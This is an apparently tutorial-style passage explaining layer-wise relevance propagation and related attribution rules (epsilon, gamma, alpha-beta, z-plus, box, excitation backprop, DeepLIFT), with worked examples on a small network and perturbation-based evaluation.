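# Layer-wise relevance propagation with hand-set and optimised rules

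## How a prediction is divided among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for one answer and works backward through the layers, splitting the score at each step, until every input feature (every pixel of a photograph, say) has a share, called its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the answer and negative relevance as evidence against it. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and tried it on handwritten digits and photographs.

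A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs, or activations, of neurons in the layer below and multiplies each one by a weight set during training. Each of these products is called a contribution. The neuron adds up the contributions and a constant called the bias, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. LRP normally explains a logit.

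### Sharing out a score and changing it

LRP addresses how much of the score a pixel accounts for. People often confuse this with how much the score would change if someone altered the pixel, which sensitivity analysis addresses using the derivative of the score with respect to each feature.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$, to show how dividing a prediction among its inputs differs from sensitivity analysis. The obvious share of feature $p$ is the term it adds, $x_p w_p$. Sensitivity analysis instead returns $w_p^2$ (or $|w_p|$), which is the same whether or not the feature is present in the image. In the paper's example photograph of a scooter in a street, the LRP map highlights the scooter, while the sensitivity map highlights stretches of empty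 road, because adding something motorbike-like there would raise the scooter score.

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that a regression coefficient describes a variable's general effect, while the coefficient times the variable's value is what the variable added to a particular prediction.

If a feature's share is its value multiplied by another term, a feature with a value of zero gets no relevance, even when its absence matters to the prediction. Bach and colleagues encountered this problem with images of digits, where blank space can be evidence. They rescaled the images so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels +1. The heatmaps for a "4" then put strong positive relevance on the empty space at the top of the digit, where a stroke would have made it a "9".

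### The basic rule

Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $z_{ij}$ for the contribution. The basic redistribution rule, known as LRP-0, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}.$$

Neuron $j$ already has relevance $R_j$. The fraction is $i$'s share of the total input to $j$, so $i$ receives that share of $R_j$. The outer sum adds up what $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance is its score, and applies the formula one layer at a time.

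For any one neuron $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so the step neither creates nor destroys relevance. This property is conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{inputs}} R.$$

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) compare the conservation of relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which the current into a junction equals the current out.

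A bias is usually treated as one more input, with activation 1, and its share of the relevance stays with it. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its total of 4 comes from contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1. The two inputs get 3 and 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 stays with the bias. In general, Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, where $R_j$ is the neuron's relevance, $b_j$ is the bias and $z_j$ is the total including the bias.

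Biases can absorb much of the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, ran LRP-0 on 200 photographs with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and found that the biases received 92% of the logit on average. The relevance assigned to pixels and biases still summed to the logit within rounding error, but the pixels accounted for only 8% of it on average, which is not quite the decomposition that the word "conservation" suggests.

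### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with no biases:

- $x = (2, 1)$
- $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$
- $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3$
- $y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3$

The output's relevance is its value, 3. LRP-0 then takes three splits.

| Neuron | Relevance it holds | Contributions into it | Result of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 3 | 6 from $h_1$, −3 from $h_2$ | $h_1$: 6, $h_2$: −3 |
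| $h_1$ | 6 | 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ | $x_1$: 4, $x_2$: 2 |
| $h_2$ | −3 | 4 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ | $x_1$: −4, $x_2$: 1 |

Adding up, $x_1$ gets $4 - 4 = 0$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 1 = 3$. The total is 3 at every layer.

In the table, neuron $h_1$ has a relevance of 6, which is twice the output, but the relevance of −3 at $h_2$ offsets the excess. The input $x_2$ receives positive relevance through $h_2$ even though its contribution there is negative, because it reduces $h_2$ and $h_2$ reduces the output.

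The relevance of $x_1$ is zero because $x_1$ raises the output through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$ by equal amounts. A reader who sees only the heatmap cannot distinguish $x_1$ from an input that connects to nothing.

### Why this equals gradient times input

When both hidden neurons are active, the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so the output simplifies to $y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2$. The gradient is $(0, 3)$. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives $(0 \cdot 2,\; 3 \cdot 1) = (0, 3)$, exactly the LRP-0 result. This much simpler method is called gradient times input.

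The match is no accident. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ at some layer. It holds at the output, where the derivative is 1. For a ReLU neuron that is switched on, the activation $a_j$ equals the sum of its contributions, bias included, which is the denominator of the rule. The two cancel:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i.$$

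An inactive neuron has no relevance to redistribute and passes no gradient, so it contributes to neither calculation. The relation therefore holds at every layer down to the input.

The argument holds only if the activation equals the sum of the contributions. Koenen and Wright state this equality for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU and credit it to Ancona and colleagues (2018). Gibaru and Nyiri prove it for networks that also contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, provided that all the relevance goes to that value. Their proof excludes the exceptional inputs at which a neuron is exactly at its switching point.

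With other nonlinearities the equality fails, sometimes badly. For a single neuron $y = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, the output is about 0.96, and LRP-0 assigns all of it to $x$. The slope there is only about 0.07, so gradient times input gives 0.14. Gibaru and Nyiri observed the same kind of gap in a full image classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses a smoother function than the ReLU and rescales its activations between layers. The rank correlation between its LRP-0 and gradient-times-input maps was 0.12.

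For ReLU networks, the equality makes LRP-0 easy to compute, since any deep learning library computes gradients, but it also means that LRP-0 inherits the noise in the gradients of deep networks. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated far faster than the score itself.

Relevances can jump when a hidden unit switches on, even if the output barely changes. In the small network, suppose $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1$ rises slowly past 0.5, where $h_2$ switches on. The output stays close to 3, but its formula changes from $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ to $y = 3x_2$, and the relevances jump from about $(1, 2)$ to $(0, 3)$. A third of the score has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$, although the input has hardly changed. VGG-16 has 13.6 million units that can switch in this way. When Gibaru and Nyiri added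 noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to photographs, a typical logit changed by 0.000005 and 176 units switched on or off. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, compared with roughly 0.1% or less for three other redistribution rules.

### What conservation leaves open

LRP-0 is one of many rules that conserve relevance. Conservation fixes only the total that a neuron passes to its inputs, so a neuron with $n$ inputs leaves $n - 1$ numbers free. The two-layer example has three splits of two shares each, so three numbers are free, and they can be chosen to give $x_1$ any relevance $r$, leaving $3 - r$ for $x_2$. The following four rules all conserve relevance exactly.

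| How each neuron splits its relevance | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributions (LRP-0) | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| In proportion to the absolute size of contributions | 2 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.87 |
| In proportion to positive contributions only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The equal split makes little sense because it ignores the weights. The split by absolute size is less obviously wrong, but Bach and colleagues use it on a one-layer model as a counterexample. Every input's share has the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction. They conclude that conservation does not guarantee that a decomposition is unique or meaningful.

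The 2015 paper also suggests that when a neuron's relevance and total are both positive, the larger of two positive contributions should get at least as large a share as the smaller one. This requirement excludes very little, and even an equal split passes because "at least as large" permits a tie. The paper defines LRP as a set of constraints and states that it is not the solution of an objective with a distinct minimum, so algorithms that give different answers can all qualify.

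So the choice of rule has to rest on an argument about what makes a good split, on how the heatmaps look, or on a measurement.

### The perturbation test

The usual measurement treats a heatmap as a ranking and checks it against the network. Cut the image into patches and rank them by relevance. Remove them one at a time, most relevant first, by overwriting them with noise or a blur, and record the class score after each removal. Then start again from the intact image and remove the least relevant patches first. If the ranking is right, the score collapses quickly in the first run and holds up for a long time in the second. Samek, Binder and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), summarise the gap as the area between the perturbation curves, or ABPC:

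$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\big) \right],$$

averaged over many images, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. A one-sided version, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), uses only the most-relevant-first run and averages the drop from the original score.

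The idea goes back to the first LRP paper, in which Bach and colleagues flipped pixels in images of digits between black and white. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance sharply lowered the prediction score and often changed the predicted digit from "3" to "8", while flipping pixels with relevance near zero had little effect.

For the test on the two-input network, "removing" an input means setting it to zero. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output from 3 to 0, removing $x_1$ lowers it only to 2, and removing both lowers it to 0. LRP-0 ranks $x_2$ first, so its ABPC is $(0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.67$. The rules that split by absolute size or by positive contributions rank $x_1$ first and score −0.67. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 even though LRP-0 gave it no relevance, because $h_2$ switches off in the process. The test doesn't penalise this because it depends only on the order of the features,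 as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit when it restates AOPC.

On VGG-16, by contrast, LRP-0 does worse than the rule that keeps only positive contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels and measured an ABPC of 0.053 for LRP-0, barely above that of a random map, and 0.431 for the positive-only rule. The values in the LRP-0 maps alternate between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, so they largely cancel within a patch and leave little basis for ranking the patches. Such scores may be unreliable, however, because a blurred or overwritten image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

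### Where optimisation can enter

For most of the method's history, people have picked rules by hand, from experience or by looking at heatmaps. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, argue that the standard advice on which rule suits which layer rests on intuitions that nobody has rigorously validated. An optimised rule instead takes its form or parameters from a stated objective, which can enter at three different places.

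LRP-0 relies on a neuron's weights to indicate what it detects, which can mislead. Suppose one input carries a useful signal plus some interference, a second input carries only the interference, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first. With a signal of 1 and interference of 5, the contributions are 6 and −5. The second input holds no information about the signal and has a weight only to cancel the interference, but its contribution makes it look like strong counter-evidence. The weights alone cannot reveal this, but over many examples one can estimate which part of the input varies with the neuron's output (the signal) and which part the weights cancel (the distractor), and then redistribute relevance according to the signal.

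A search procedure can also tune a rule's parameters, such as how heavily to count negative contributions, against a quality score. Zhang and colleagues do this layer by layer for VGG-16 with an evolutionary search, which samples candidate settings, scores the resulting heatmaps on a batch of 64 images and shifts toward the settings that scored best. The search does not change the form of the rule, which a person wrote. The concern is that the search will find settings that score well even if the score is a poor measure of heatmap quality.

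The most recent approach finds the redistribution by solving an optimisation problem, whereas the 2015 paper said LRP did not come from one. Gibaru and Nyiri consider all the ways relevance could flow through a network while being conserved at every neuron. They then choose the flow whose proportions differ least from a given reference, using relative entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of proportions. Each reference gives exactly one such flow. If the reference is the signed contributions, the result is LRP-0; if it is only the positive contributions, the result is the rule in the last row of the table of four. They state explicitly that their theorem does not guarantee a faithful explanation. It also does not determine which reference to use, so someone must still choose one.

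## Rules set by hand and what each does to a neuron

LRP-0 has no settings. The other hand-set rules use the same backward pass and change only the fraction that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, so one neuron is enough to illustrate most of their effects. For example, a neuron with input activations (4, 1, 1), weights (1, 2, −2), no bias and a relevance of 4 receives contributions of 4, 2 and −2 from its inputs. Because these contributions also sum to 4, LRP-0 gives each input a relevance equal to its contribution.

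| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 5.33 | 2.67 | −4 | 4 |
| Z-plus | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Flat | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| W-squared | 0.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 4 |
| Box, inputs between 0 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 | 4 |

The third input lowers the neuron's total, and the rules disagree about it completely, with shares from −4 to 3.

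In the formulas below, $z_j$ is the total of neuron $j$, including its bias, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share of $R_j$ that goes to input $i$. Adding these shares over all $j$ gives $R_i$. A superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive numbers with zero.

### When contributions nearly cancel

LRP-0 divides by the neuron's total, which can be tiny even when the contributions are large. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 10 and −9.99 and a relevance of 1. The total is 0.01, so the shares are 1000 and −999. They still add up to 1, but if the second contribution moves to −9.98, the shares drop to 500 and −499. Koenen and Wright warn that in very deep networks such magnified values can accumulate until they approach the limits of floating-point numbers.

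The danger depends on where the relevance of 1 came from. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, so an activation of 0.01 can hold a relevance of 1 only if the gradient is 100. The small denominator then cancels algebraically. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that computing gradient times input directly avoids the numerical problem, although the two large opposing shares remain. If the layers above use some other rule, the relevance is not tied to the activation in this way, and dividing by the small denominator can seriously distort the result.

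The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

where the sign of zero counts as positive. The sign factor pushes the denominator away from zero on whichever side it already lies. In the example neuron, ε = 1 turns the denominator from 4 into 5, every share shrinks by a fifth, and 0.8 of the relevance disappears into the stabiliser.

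The rule shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so it keeps their proportions but changes the balance between neurons. A neuron loses the fraction $\varepsilon/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, which for ε = 1 is 20% at a total of 4 and 99% at a total of 0.01. In the second case, shares of 1000 and −999 become 9.90 and −9.89. Neurons whose positive and negative evidence nearly cancels therefore contribute much less to the explanation, and Koenen and Wright note that this can make the results sparser and less noisy.

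Adding ε breaks conservation, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. The right value also depends on the scale of the layer. An ε of 1 has a large effect where totals are around 1 but makes almost no difference where they are around 100. The default in Zennit, a toolkit for the PyTorch library, is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero but otherwise changes little, reducing the share of 1000 to 999.9. According to Zennit's documentation, people sometimes use much larger values, for which "stabiliser" is no longer a good description. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* reports ε = 1 for the classification layer of a network that analyses tissue images.

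### Favouring positive contributions

The gamma rule stabilises the denominator without losing relevance, by enlarging the positive weights:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

A positive bias grows by the same factor. With γ = 1, the weights (1, 2, −2) become (2, 4, −2) and the contributions become 8, 4 and −2. The relevance of 4 then splits into 3.2, 1.6 and −0.8. Software packages usually cite *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) as the source of the rule.

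At γ = 0 the gamma rule is the same as LRP-0, and as γ grows the negative shares shrink towards zero. The third input of the example neuron gets −2 at γ = 0, −1.45 at 0.25, −0.8 at 1 and −0.125 at 10. The default is 0.25 in both Zennit and the Julia toolkit documented in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.99, even γ = 0.25 shrinks the shares from 1000 and −999 to about 5 and −4.

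The formula assumes non-negative activations and a positive total. Suppose the contributions are 2 and −3, as could happen at a negative logit. With γ = 0.5 they become 3 and −3, so the denominator is zero, which is the problem the rule was meant to prevent. Negative activations cause a different problem, since enlarging a positive weight then enlarges a negative contribution. Both toolkits include a generalised version that enlarges the contributions with the same sign as the total.

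The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions in two separate sums:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Any bias is added to the sum with the same sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the example neuron's positive contributions split 8 in the ratio 4 to 2, and its negative contribution receives −4. The rule divides positive and negative contributions by separate sums, so the nearly cancelling neuron's inputs receive 2 and −1. Bach and colleagues introduced both this rule and the epsilon rule, and proposed this one to stabilise the calculation without losing relevance.

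The 2015 paper's formula has a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1, so its β is the negative of the one above. The paper illustrates the formula with α = β = 1/2. On the example neuron, this gives shares of 1.33, 0.67 and 2, and the share of 2 goes to the one input that lowers the total. Using α = 2 and β = 1 from the minus-sign version in this formula turns 4 units of relevance into 12.

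A more serious weakness is that the rule fixes the split between positive and negative relevance in advance. Inputs with negative contributions together receive $-\beta R_j$, however small those contributions are. If the third weight of the example neuron were −0.02 instead of −2, and the neuron's relevance were still 4, the third input would still get −4. If that weight were zero, the neuron would have no negative contributions and the second fraction would be 0/0. Treating that fraction as zero would give the inputs a total relevance of 8 instead of 4.

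Setting α = 1 and β = 0 avoids all of this and gives the z-plus rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, interpret $z_{ij}^+$ as the amount by which neuron $i$ excites neuron $j$. In ReLU layers, the rule also follows from a Taylor expansion of the neuron if the inputs are non-negative. Zennit's version also accepts negative inputs, so the product of a negative activation and a negative weight counts as excitation.

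Every fraction in the z-plus rule lies between 0 and 1, so if the output score is positive, every neuron in every layer receives relevance between 0 and that score. This makes the rule very stable. The neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.99 passes its relevance of 1 to the first input, and still does so when −9.99 becomes −9.98.

### Rules for the input layer

Rules built on contributions give nothing to an input whose value is zero. Inside a network this rarely looks odd, but in an image it can leave every black pixel blank. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into this with a network that plays Atari video games. The network receives four grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the black background has the value zero. They used z-plus in every layer except the lowest, where they switched to the w-squared rule so that relevance could reach all pixels:

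$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j.$$

This formula does not include the activations, so a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image. In the example neuron, the weights (1, 2, −2) have squares 1, 4 and 4, so the first input gets the least relevance even though it contributes the most. The toolkits suggest the rule for first layers whose inputs have no fixed bounds.

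The flat rule drops the weights as well and gives each of the $n_j$ inputs of neuron $j$ an equal share:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j}\, R_j.$$

An equal split is reasonable for a last step in which nothing better is known, but it makes little sense for a whole network. Bach and colleagues used it for an older kind of image classifier that describes an image by hand-designed features, each computed from a small patch. They had no weights for individual pixels within a patch, so they spread each feature's relevance evenly over it. In a patch 36 pixels on a side, for example, each pixel received 1/1296 of the feature's relevance. The resulting heatmap could not show detail finer than the patches, and blank pixels near a shape took on the colour of the shape. In a neural network, the flat rule blurs the map in the same way over the input area of a first-layer neuron.

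Pixels usually do have bounds, and the box rule makes use of them. If pixel $i$ can range from $l_i$ to $h_i$, then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( z_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j.$$

The numerator is the pixel's contribution minus the lowest contribution it could have made. A pixel contributes least at its darkest value if its weight is positive, and at its brightest if its weight is negative. Suppose the inputs of the example neuron range from 0 to 10. The first two could have contributed as little as 0, so their numerators are 4 and 2. The third contributed −2 but could have contributed −20, so its numerator is 18 and it receives 3 of the 4 units of relevance.

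This differs from the −2 under LRP-0 because the two rules measure different things. The third pixel lowers the neuron's activation a little at a value of 1 and would lower it much more at 10, so the box rule gives the pixel positive relevance for being dark. A black pixel under a negative weight can therefore get relevance, which no rule based on contributions alone would give it.

The bounds have to match the numbers that enter the network, and many pipelines normalise images first. If a pipeline subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. With incorrect bounds of 0 and 1, some numerators could turn negative and the denominator could again approach zero. Zennit accepts separate bounds for each colour channel because normalisation usually differs between channels.

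### What z-plus hides

The two-layer network from the first section outputs 3 for the input $x = (2, 1)$. Near that input, the output equals $3x_2$, so small changes in $x_1$ don't affect it, and LRP-0 gives $x_1$ zero relevance.

The output neuron receives contributions of 6 from $h_1$ and −3 from $h_2$. Z-plus drops the negative contribution, so $h_1$ receives all 3 units of relevance. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so $x_1$ receives 2 units and $x_2$ receives 1. Although $x_1$ lowers the output through $h_2$ by as much as it raises it through $h_1$, z-plus ignores the path through $h_2$.

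| Rule in both layers | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 3 |
| Z-plus | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The epsilon rule still gives $x_1$ zero relevance but loses a quarter of the relevance in each layer. The gamma rule gives results between those of LRP-0 and z-plus. The total in the last row is 9 because $h_1$ receives 6 units of relevance and, having no negative contributions, passes on 12.

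The relevance of 2 that z-plus gives $x_1$ is not entirely wrong, because removing $x_1$ lowers the output, as the perturbation test in the first section showed. A relevance of zero misses this effect. But removing $x_2$ lowers the output more, so z-plus ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

People accept this because the maps are much easier to read. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Early in the game, the maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues produced put almost all the relevance on the ball. Once the network had dug a tunnel through the wall, a patch of relevance stayed above the bricks, where a trapped ball scores quickly, even while the ball was below them. A viewer can see the strategy without training in the method. The advantage goes beyond readability, since z-plus also did far better than LRP-0 in Gibaru and Nyiri's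 perturbation test on VGG-16.

The map does not show evidence against the answer. An input with a strongly negative contribution gets zero relevance, the same as an unconnected input. Contributions of 4, 2 and −2 produce the same split of relevance as 4, 2 and −5.9, although the neuron is almost switched off in the second case. With enough layers, the map may hardly depend on which class it is supposed to explain.

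### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the z-plus formula through work on visual attention. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, they wanted to locate objects in photographs using classifiers trained only on image-level labels. They started from a model of human vision in which neurons compete and the winner in each layer passes the competition down to the neurons that feed it. They made each contest random, whereas the older model had picked a definite winner and so produced an all-or-nothing map.

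The process begins at an output neuron, such as the one for "elephant". From a winning neuron $j$, the next winner is one of its inputs, drawn with probability

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}.$$

Inputs with negative weights can only inhibit $j$, so they cannot win. The relevance of a neuron is its overall chance of being a winner:

$$P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid j)\, P(j).$$

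One backward pass computes all the probabilities exactly, so no random draws are needed. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), which extends the method to recurrent networks, notes that the probabilities have the same sum in every layer. This is the conservation property of layer-wise relevance propagation.

For non-negative activations, $P(i \mid j)$ is the z-plus fraction. On the two-layer network, a walk from the output always goes to $h_1$, then to $x_1$ with probability 2/3 or to $x_2$ with probability 1/3. Multiplying by the output score of 3 gives the z-plus relevances, 2 and 1. The methods differ when a neuron has a positive bias, because z-plus normally assigns the bias a share of the relevance and excitation backpropagation never does. They also differ at the pixels. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer because mean-subtracted pixels can be negative, which would make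 the probabilities invalid. For activation functions such as tanh that can be negative, they shift the activations so that the lowest possible value becomes zero.

The probabilistic reading implicitly assumes that a neuron's activation rises with the confidence that some visual feature is present. It also has the same weakness as z-plus. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" still highlighted the zebra.

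The remedy restores the negative weights only at the top of the network. For the elephant neuron, it constructs an imaginary "not elephant" neuron with all the weights negated, subtracts this neuron's probabilities from those of the original, and passes the difference down, so neurons that support both cancel out. Because the calculation is linear in the starting signal, a single backward pass below the top layer is enough.

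In the two-layer network, the output's weights are 2 and −1, so the negated neuron has weights −2 and 1, and its winner is always $h_2$. The difference is +1 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. One layer down, $h_1$ passes 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. The only positive weight into $h_2$ is from $x_1$, so $h_2$ passes its whole −1 there. The totals are −1/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$. The method sets negative values to zero at the end, so only $x_2$ remains, as under LRP-0.

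### DeepLIFT and the reference input

DeepLIFT changes what the method explains. LRP divides the output score itself. DeepLIFT divides the difference between that score and the score for a reference input, which stands for some neutral case, such as an all-black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on each of the two inputs and record how far every neuron has moved from its reference activation. Writing Δ for such a difference, they require that the scores $C$ of the inputs add up to the change in the output $t$:

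$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

To get from one layer to the next, they define a multiplier, $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t}/\Delta x$, which is like a derivative over a finite step. Multipliers combine by a chain rule, as derivatives do, so one backward pass is again enough. For the weighted sum in a neuron, each input's multiplier is its weight. For the nonlinear function that follows, the simplest choice is the Rescale rule, which divides the change in its output by the change in its input.

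Unlike LRP-0, DeepLIFT loses no relevance to biases, because they are the same in the runs on the input and the reference and so cancel out. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input just above 10. Its output is barely above zero, but gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns the input only the small output it caused.

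The finite step also helps where the gradient is zero. Consider $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $x = (1, 1)$. The output is 1, and removing either input leaves it at 1 because the other is sufficient. The gradient is zero, and LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the bias. Relative to a reference of $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0, the ReLU's input is lower by 2 and its output is lower by 1. The Rescale multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each input gets a score of 0.5.

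DeepLIFT's attributions depend on the reference. Because the two-layer network has no biases, using $(0, 0)$ as the reference makes every reference activation zero, and the Rescale rule reproduces LRP-0 exactly, assigning 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. With $(0, 1)$ as the reference, the reference output is 2, and DeepLIFT assigns the difference of 1 entirely to $x_1$, the only input that changed. Both results are correct, but they explain differences from different references. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference according to what one wants to measure a difference against. They used black images for handwritten digits, and for DNA sequences either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

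The Rescale rule can also miss inputs that work together. For example, the smaller of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. For inputs of 3 and 2, the Rescale rule with a reference of zero gives all the credit to the 2, as does gradient times input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes entering a neuron separately. It measures how much the positive part changes the neuron's output when added before the negative part and when added after it, and averages the two. It does the same for the negative part. For the inputs 3 and 2, this gives each a score of 1.

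In the two-layer network, with a reference of zero, the ReLU at $h_2$ receives a positive change of 4 from $x_1$ and a negative change of −1 from $x_2$. The positive part raises the neuron's output by 4 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, an average of 3.5. The negative part has no effect if it comes first, because the ReLU is already at zero, and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. At $h_1$ nothing cancels, and the inputs get 2 and 1. With the output weights of 2 and −1, the scores are

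$$x_1: 2 \cdot 2 - 3.5 = 0.5, \qquad x_2: 2 \cdot 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.$$

These scores are also the exact Shapley values for this network. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, is the effect of adding an input, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. In larger networks RevealCancel only approximates Shapley values. The score of 0.5 for $x_1$ seems fairer than the 0 from LRP-0 or the 2 from z-plus, because $x_1$ adds nothing on its own and adds 1 once $x_2$ is present.

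RevealCancel also avoids the jump described in the first section, where the LRP-0 relevances change abruptly as $h_2$ switches on. With a reference of zero, the Rescale scores jump in the same way, but the RevealCancel scores stay at about (0.5, 2.5) on both sides of the switching point.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel worked better than erasing those chosen with Rescale, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from the reference) or the other backward-pass methods they tried. They also inserted two short DNA patterns in random sequences and trained a network to recognise when both were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes assigned no importance to one of the patterns, and RevealCancel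 corrected this.

On the DNA task, however, using RevealCancel in every layer made the maps noisier. An inactive convolutional neuron may have received only noise, but RevealCancel can still assign scores to its inputs because it considers the positive part without the negative. The cleanest maps came from using the Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer above them, a combination chosen by hand after comparing the results.

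## Preparing the network and assigning rules to layers

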